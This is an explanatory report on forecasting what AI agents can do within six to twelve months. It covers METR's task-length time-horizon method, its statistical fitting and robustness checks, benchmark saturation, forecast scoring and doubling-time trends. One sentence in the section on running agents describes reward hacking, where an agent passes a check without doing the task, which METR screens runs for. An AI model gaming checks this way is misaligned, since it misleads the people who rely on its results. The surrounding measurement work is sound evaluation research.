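# Forecasting what AI agents will be able to do in six to twelve months, and why longer forecasts are unreliable

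## What does a six-to-twelve-month capability forecast predict?

A capability forecast for AI agents predicts which tasks they will be able to do by a given date. Forecasters usually extend the trend in measurements of past models. Some rely more on judgement, and the companies that build agents also know something about their unreleased models. Forecasts six to twelve months ahead inform decisions about products, budgets, safety tests and rules. Forecasts many years ahead, such as those of when machines will be able to do most human work, have to extrapolate much further from the same evidence.

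An agent is an AI model that has tools and can take many steps on its own towards a goal. A model alone only produces text, so programmers surround it with software, called a scaffold, that turns some of that text into actions. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or computation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes this set-up in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The jobs can be quite mundane. When OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed filling out online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software.

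OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

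### When a task is agent-executable

A task is agent-executable when an agent completes it to an acceptable standard, at a stated success rate and cost, without a person stepping in. Changing any of these conditions can make a task no longer agent-executable.

For example, an online shop's software might have a bug that charges sales tax twice whenever a customer corrects the delivery address. A competent developer who has never seen the code would need about two hours to fix it. Can an agent fix the bug instead?

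Whether an agent can fix a bug depends on what counts as fixed. By a lenient standard, a fix is good if it passes automated tests. SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, uses this standard. Project maintainers also want code that others can read, that follows the project's conventions, and that corrects the fault instead of hiding it. They rejected half of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short digest of METR's research. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of such bugs produces an acceptable fix for about 40% of them. The digest dates from April, and newer agents may do better, but anyone who forecasts that "agents will fix this kind of bug" still has to say which standard they mean.

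A 50% success rate is also ambiguous. The agent might have an even chance on every bug, or it might always fix half of them and never the other half. METR found a mix of the two. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This affects whether it is worth trying again. If each attempt at the tax bug has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one good fix (1 − 0.5⁵). If the bug is one that this agent never solves, all five fixes will be bad.

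A shop that releases fixes without human review needs a success rate well above 50%. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) pointed out that some tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

Cost can be put into a small formula. Suppose the developer's two hours cost $200, an attempt by the agent costs *c*, checking the result costs *r*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the developer does the job after all. The expected bill with the agent is then *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*) × $200, which beats $200 only if *c* + *r* is less than *p* × $200. With $20 for the attempt and $50 for the check, the agent pays for itself at any success rate above 35%. If the attempt costs $130, the rate has to exceed 90%. (This assumes that the check catches every bad fix. If some get through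 to customers, the bar rises again.)

A score also leaves out how long an agent takes to finish a task. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. The score rose by about seven points, and the time per task fell by nearly half.

The last condition is that the agent finishes the task without human help. A person may inspect the finished fix, but if a developer has to tell the agent halfway through that it is looking in the wrong file, the agent did not execute the task. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported in September 2026 that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Counting those as the agent's own successes would have more than doubled its success rate.

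Rescued work can still be valuable, but researchers measure that value separately, as uplift, which is how much more people get done with AI than without it, or with a newer model than with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain, but it doesn't show whether either model could have done the job alone.

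The automation boundary separates tasks that are agent-executable from tasks that are not. It moves when models improve, but also when prices fall, work becomes easier to check, or users accept more errors. The boundary is therefore different for a bank and a hobbyist who use the same agent on the same day.

### Four things a forecast can be about

Someone who says "AI will be able to do X by next year" may mean that AI will reach a benchmark score, complete a specific task, be used at work or have an economic effect. These predictions are easy to confuse, and one can come true while another fails.

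A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Scores are convenient to forecast because they are published often. On the original OSWorld, for example, the best agents' accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But test designers need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this tilts benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks.

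Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Stanford HAI finds that tests designed to last for years now saturate in months. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. If two tasks out of a hundred are broken, for example, it is about 98%. A forecast that a model will go from 94% to 97% on such a test gives very little information about what new things the model will be able to do.

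A named task is a specific job with a specific standard. OpenAI set itself the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) it declared the goal met. Forecasts of this kind are closer to what most people want to know, but whether they come true depends heavily on how the task is defined. In this case OpenAI chose the target, worked towards it and judged the result. Models can do worse when judged by an outside standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Two of the six lead Epoch's own capability index, a single number per model that Epoch estimates from scores on many benchmarks.

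Use at work means the tasks people actually give to agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI said the rise can reflect more activity, a switch to more expensive models, or changes in how the agents behave, so it shouldn't be read as a 62% gain in ability. The company's 46% success rate is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. If they learn to stop assigning tasks that agents are likely to fail, the rate will rise even if the agents haven't improved.

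Economic effects, such as revenue, employment or productivity, are the targets least directly tied to the model, because they depend on prices, customers and how quickly firms reorganise as well as on what agents can do. The AI Futures Project's yearly survey, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, asked for predictions of benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. In the previous round, participants as a group predicted too little revenue even though they were about right on benchmarks.

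### Stating and scoring a forecast

A careful forecast gives a range of outcomes with probabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, recounts her January 2026 forecast of the longest "time horizon" that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, meaning she thought the result was equally likely to be above or below that. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were around 15 and 40 hours, so she saw a 20% chance of a result below that range and a 20% chance of one above it. To combine a group's forecasts, the AI Futures Project takes the median of everyone's medians, so that one extreme guess hardly changes the result.

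Cotra's forecast involves two lengths of time that readers often confuse. The time horizon is the length of a task, measured by how long a human expert needs to complete it. The lead time is the time between making the forecast and the date it is for. Her median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours at a lead time of eleven and a half months. Neither number is how long an agent works, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

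To score a forecast, one compares the stated probability with what happened. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the two, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Cotra gave a 20% chance to a time horizon above 40 hours. If the time horizon is above 40 hours at the end of the year, that part of her forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64; otherwise, it scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A confident forecast therefore scores better than a 50% forecast if it is right and much worse if it is wrong, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

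It takes many forecasts, not a single result, to show whether a forecaster's percentages deserve trust. The test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance each, about one in five of them will happen.

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution, the outcome to compare it with, and for AI that outcome is often hard to establish. By March, METR's estimate for the new model Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval runs from far below Cotra's 20th percentile to far above her 80th, so if the year had ended on such a measurement, nobody could have said where in her range the truth lay. The interval was so wide because METR's test had too few long tasks left that the best models might fail. In May METR added a warning that its measurements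 above 16 hours were unreliable, which meant the test could not reliably measure even Cotra's median. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks. That helps, but it also means that the test changed between the forecast and its resolution. A well-written question specifies in advance the source, the date, and what happens if the source changes its method.

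### Who looks six to twelve months ahead

Product teams forecast agent capabilities because a product that takes nine months to build will run on models that do not exist when the work begins. Laboratories need to know which safeguards their next models will require. Governments have to decide whether a rule written around today's agents will still make sense when it takes effect. Forecasting groups such as the AI Futures Project, whose survey for 2025 ranked 413 forecasters, collect predictions partly to find out who forecasts accurately. Evaluators may depend on short forecasts most of all. Like most benchmark developers, METR mainly builds tasks that current models cannot do but may manage within one or two years, so every new test depends on a forecast. If the designers underestimate progress, models saturate the test soon after it appears.

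Six to twelve months is roughly one planning cycle, such as a yearly budget, a hiring round or a product roadmap, and it spans several model releases. METR's log of measurements lists five successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A forecast at this range is a claim about the next few models, and the first of them may already be running inside a lab. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23, almost seven weeks before the model's release on November 9, so outsiders who made a forecast that October were partly predicting what a few people had already seen. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with automatically checkable results, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

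## How does task length measure what an agent can do?

A score on an ordinary benchmark applies only to that benchmark. A model that solves 65% of one set of coding problems might solve 10% or 90% of another, and the best models soon score near the maximum on both. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) proposed the time horizon as a scale that can measure both very weak and very strong models. METR has since applied the method to dozens of models.

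The paper's examples include tasks that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to several hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes about three seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, when the programmer has to infer the rules from examples, takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program for testing stock trades to run on a graphics processor, making the program 30 times faster. An agent usually succeeds at the short tasks and fails at the long ones, and its time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success.

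### Timing people and running agents

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

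These timings are slow to collect and incomplete. The original paper used more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in total. Just over half of the attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded (286 of 558). When METR has no usable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29% in the set that METR used from January 2026.

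To test an agent, METR first chooses a scaffold by trying the model on a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent on every task in the main set, typically six to eight times, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. People then review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a pass without doing the task.

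A measured time horizon depends on both the model and the scaffold. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks in both set-ups and got a time horizon of 94 minutes in the old one and 78 minutes in the new one.

### From success rates to a time horizon

METR now has a human time for each task and a success rate for each agent on it. Through these points it fits a logistic curve, a falling S-shape that statisticians often use for outcomes that are either yes or no. In the notation of METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, slightly rearranged, the chance that an agent completes a task is

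p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and the formula gives one half, whatever *β* is. Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so increasing a task's length from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds of success as increasing it from one hour to two.

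Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are then 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Each time the tasks become four times longer, the odds fall to a quarter of what they were, which means that *β* is 1. The 50% horizon is two hours. To find the horizon at any other success rate, one turns the formula round:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

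For 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of two hours, the half hour the example started with. With a *β* of 0.5, the 50% horizon could still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be only seven and a half minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on short tasks.

METR fits the curve by choosing the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. Each task's weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 versions of the same puzzle have as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

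METR estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap. It randomly draws task families from its data, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, allowing repeats at each step, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates. A wide range mostly reflects how much the estimate could have changed with a different selection of tasks.

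In the original paper, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. The gap was about tenfold for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Those two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.6, and the resulting curve gives a 74% chance of success on a two-hour task like the double sales tax bug.

A software team that wants to release fixes without review would find the 99% horizon more useful. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 80% horizon isn't fully separate from the 50% horizon. Both are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, so a curve that is slightly too flat can make the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long.

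### Longer tasks for stronger agents

The task suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 came from a collection called HCAST and ranged from a minute to around 30 hours. The remaining seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. On this suite the best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. By the end of the year Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 289 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, opens with the question of what that figure, given as "4 hours and 50 minutes", means.

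By then the suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. Only 14 of the 170 took people eight hours or more, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to 21 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, describes a larger suite of 228 tasks. METR had added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty or easy to cheat. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the other 26.

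The table gives 50% time horizons in minutes on both suites, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Most of the new estimates fall inside the old intervals, and the interval for Opus 4.5 became much narrower. But the estimate for the weakest model in the table fell by more than half and the estimates for the strongest two rose, so progress across the same models now looks faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. It considers the new suite better overall, but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

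In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its own software. The fitting procedure had contained a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. For strong models this raised the 50% horizon. Without the penalty, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6 went from 14 and a half hours to 11 hours and 59 minutes. (The figures in the table date from before the correction.)

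Two months later, the larger suite, which had no task longer than about 30 hours, was also running out of tasks long enough to measure new models. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on May 8, the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list.

Kinniment and colleagues included much longer tasks in their November 2026 update to try to fix this. The update also has more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, more than three times the March estimate for Opus 4.6, though the two figures come from different task suites and the newer one is only a round number.

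### What a twelve-hour horizon does not mean

A horizon of 12 hours means that the agent would complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, if they resemble the tasks it was tested on. The agent itself may take more or less time. The test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields, it found that horizons grew at similar rates but had very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent could have a horizon of days in one kind of work and minutes in another.

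A long task also has to be one piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR means something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR times professionals who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean 12 hours of an experienced employee's work. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix a small number of issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintain that code. If the ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to work that takes a maintainer roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

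The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions, nobody else involved, and results that a program can mark. Agents do worse on messier tasks and on those that call for judgement. Naam finds a large gap between horizons on METR's scale and what AI companies see internally.

### How far off could the number be?

Even for tidy software tasks, the number depends on choices METR could reasonably have made differently. The March note tested many of these choices, mainly on Opus 4.6, which was then the strongest model and therefore the closest to the limit of what the task suite could measure. The table shows how Opus 4.6's 50% horizon changes under different choices.

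| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| The same slope *β* for all models | a little over 8 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out the tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusting for errors and leaving out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

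In the second row, extra successes on very easy tasks shorten the 50% horizon because they make the fitted curve steeper. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Those failures flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the 50% horizon shrinks to nine hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

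METR tested each method by leaving out one family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The most accurate predictions came from using a common slope for all models, whereas the published method gives each model its own. By this test, the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so a model might have seen some of them in training. Dropping those tasks changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. A handful of machine-learning problems accounted for nearly all of that drop, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate and Opus 4.6 is very good at this type of problem. If so, leaving the tasks out doesn't make the estimate more accurate, but the drop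 still shows that a few tasks can move it by hours.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' guesses are within a factor of four. In such noisy data, the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be overestimates, which exaggerates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate by how much, METR added more noise, measured the effect and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR warns against relying on the corrected figure because the same amount of added noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

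Most of METR's alternatives lower the estimate, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found a correction that raises it. METR ignores the attempts of people who gave up or got a task wrong, so the recorded time for a hard task comes only from those who completed it. Including the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. We can't simply add up these corrections, because they come from different analyses, but a reader who has seen only the downward ones would be too confident that the published numbers are too high.

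ErnestScribbler also asked what would happen if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time, which is how long it takes the best models' horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles too, so the trend line moves up without getting steeper.

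One exception, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR, is that the most able people may have attempted the hardest tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones, and agents' horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. The choice of tasks also matters. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on METR's first suite to 131 on the second, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's analysis. So the trend is robust to errors in the human times that affect short and long tasks alike, but less robust to a new set of tasks.

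METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions, and notes that the other reasonable choices generally leave the result inside the published interval. This is only modestly reassuring for Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lowest figure in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes, is barely inside it.

### Is a tenfold increase always the same step?

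In METR's curve, every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption with the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend but in this case never falls. They combined it with item-response theory, a statistical method used in many standardised exams to estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, based on who answered which questions correctly. This let them estimate a task's difficulty from how agents did on it, with human time as additional evidence.

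The line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is only slightly harder for an agent than a two-minute one. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

Nguyen and Fithian also used their model to predict results on task families it hadn't seen, and it was more accurate than a standard logistic fit on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding hardly changes recent estimates. It matters more for interpreting past progress, because part of the rise from GPT-4's few minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour lay across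 this flat stretch.

The 228 tasks end at around 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way for tasks that take people a week or a month. If difficulty again barely rises over some range of lengths, a small improvement in the models would greatly increase the measured horizon. If it rises steeply, the horizon could almost stop growing even while the models keep improving. METR has moved into this range of longer tasks with its November 2026 suite.

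Repeated runs also provide less information than they seem to. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an agent's runs on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. Running an agent eight times on one task is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on eight different tasks.

Item-response theory gives each model an ability score, which doesn't have to be in hours. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores in their reanalysis, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). METR's numbers are therefore a very good summary of how well a model does across the whole suite. They are less trustworthy as literal task lengths, and Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the line really does bend, the quantity METR calculates shouldn't be called a time horizon.

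### Measuring without a natural unit

Saying whether progress is steady or speeding up requires a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of capability, as metres do for height. In hours, the step from Opus 4.5 (about five) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) is larger than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it is only a little more than one, while GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are more than six doublings apart. Both descriptions fit the same test results, so better statistics can't settle which scale is right.

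Switching to another measure doesn't help. Epoch's capability index has risen roughly in a straight line while time horizons, plotted in hours, have curved steeply upwards. The index's units depend on the assumptions of a statistical model, while time horizons are based on how long people take to do the tasks. It's also hard to separate progress in AI models from changes in the tests, because designers keep choosing new tasks that suit current models.

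This rules out some popular claims, such as that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as capable, but it is much less of a problem for forecasting. The prediction "By next December an agent will complete half of the 100-hour tasks in this suite" can be checked regardless of how much capability 100 hours represents. The steady growth in horizons also isn't built into the method. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the calculation doesn't use the models' release dates, and they don't dispute the exponential trend. A time horizon is also easier to understand than an index value. A manager who has never heard of item-response theory can roughly picture a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours and consider whether an even chance of success on it would be useful.

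Task length measures what an agent can do only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for agents. It is a good guide on METR's software tasks, apart from the flat stretch, but it was a poor one when METR tried the method on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study that found it was also a poor guide for a broad range of tasks from the labour market. Researchers can still calculate a 50% horizon in such fields, but a longer horizon would be little evidence that the agent can handle longer tasks.

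## How is a trend extended six to twelve months ahead?

The simplest way to forecast a time horizon is to assume that it will keep doubling at its recent pace. This takes two numbers, the longest horizon of any agent today and the doubling time:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of four months, for example, eight months contain two doublings, so the horizon becomes four times as long.

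In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. Their naive extrapolation reaches 200-hour tasks in July 2027, about eight months after their update. The horizon would double 2.2 times in those eight months, growing by a factor of 4.7. This implies a present horizon of about 43 hours, which agrees with Faisal's report that the best models finish tasks of about a working week. The table starts from 43 hours and uses the estimated doubling time and both ends of its interval.

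| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Horizon in May 2027 | Growth in 12 months | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 months | 2.3× | 100 hours | 5.5× | 230 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.2× | 140 hours | 10× | 430 hours |
| 2.1 months | 7.2× | 310 hours | 52× | 2,300 hours |

After six months, the fastest forecast is about three times the slowest. After twelve, it is almost ten times the slowest, because doubling the lead time squares the ratio between them (3.2 × 3.2 is about 10). The slowest forecast for November 2027 is about six working weeks, and the fastest is more than a working year.

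The same forecast looks less vague as a date. Turned round, the formula becomes

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

With the fastest doubling time in the interval, the horizon reaches 200 hours in 4.7 months, and with the slowest it takes 10.9 months, which puts the date between April and October 2027. If the trend holds, a product team can therefore expect a 200-hour horizon by the end of 2027 without knowing which doubling time in the interval is correct.

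These figures treat the starting value of 43 hours as exact, but METR (2026) reports that its choice of tasks often makes such estimates uncertain by a factor of two either way. That equals one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress. Six months ahead, uncertainty about the starting value matters about as much as uncertainty about the doubling time. The first could move the central forecast of 140 hours to 70 or 280, and the second could move it to 100 or 310. Twelve months ahead, most of the risk of forecasting far too low comes from the doubling time.

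If the forecast is checked against a later METR measurement, some of the error in the starting value cancels out, because mistakes in the human completion times that affect all tasks alike don't change the growth rate. The error doesn't cancel out for a company that wants to give an agent its own 100-hour job, because the company needs the forecast number of hours to be right.

The formula also gives a smooth curve, while new models raise the best measured horizon in steps. If no release sets a record for three months, that horizon falls behind the curve by a factor of 1.8 even though the trend hasn't changed. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and can take much longer to publish the result, so a forecast for December should specify whether it covers models released or measurements published by then.

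### How the estimate fell from seven months to 3.6

To estimate a doubling time, a forecaster plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. On METR's January 2026 suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. But the 95% intervals of the two horizons are so wide that combining their extremes gives doubling times from two to 13 months. Fitting the line to many models averages out much of this noise.

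A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

Kwa and colleagues published the first estimate in March 2025, a doubling about every seven months. They noticed that models since 2024 seemed to be improving faster, but there were too few of these models to be sure. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave separate figures for 2024 and 2025. METR (2026) then published estimates for models since 2023 along with its larger task suite.

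| Published | Basis | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| August 2025 | models of 2024 | 185 days (6.1 months) | 3.9× |
| August 2025 | models of 2025 | 135 days (4.4 months) | 6.5× |
| January 2026 | models since 2023, first suite | 165 days (5.4 months) | 4.6× |
| January 2026 | models since 2023, larger suite | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9× |
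| November 2026 | newest suite, with much longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10× |

The estimated doubling time fell from seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 in November 2026, but this doesn't necessarily mean that progress became twice as fast, because the models and tasks used for the estimate also changed. The fall from seven months to 5.4 came from dropping the models before 2023 and adding those of 2025. The fall from 5.4 to 4.3 came from changing the tasks. The last estimate, 3.6, uses both newer models and a new task suite, and its interval (2.1 to 4.9 months) includes 4.3. So the November figures don't show that the pace has changed since January, although they are hard to reconcile with a doubling time of seven months.

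The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes can't explain the fast pace since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that model's horizon was already longer than 30 minutes.

A forecaster also has to decide how far back the data should go. A long record includes more models and is less noisy, but it averages in an older pace that may no longer hold. Using only recent models tracks the present pace more closely, but a single unusual model can skew the trend. Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how much this choice can change the result. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run pace gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 because the recent pace might be faster. A doubling time of 4.3 months, which METR published two weeks later, would have given about 42 hours, just above her 80th percentile.

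### Which curve forecasts best?

Forecasters can better choose between a long and a short record, or between a straight line and one that bends, by checking which would have predicted well in the past. The most detailed test of this kind, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability.

Two of the measures are Epoch's capability index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third is an index Epoch built from several maths tests, including its very hard FrontierMath. The fourth is a similar index built from WeirdML, which tests models on writing code for unusual machine-learning problems. In the table, *y* is the measure, *t* is the time in years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are constants to be fitted.

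| Curve | Formula | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with an optional bend | One or two segments | The pace changes at most once, at a date found from the data |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
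| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | The pace rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because the time horizons are already logarithms, the straight line means a constant doubling time, and the exponential means a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

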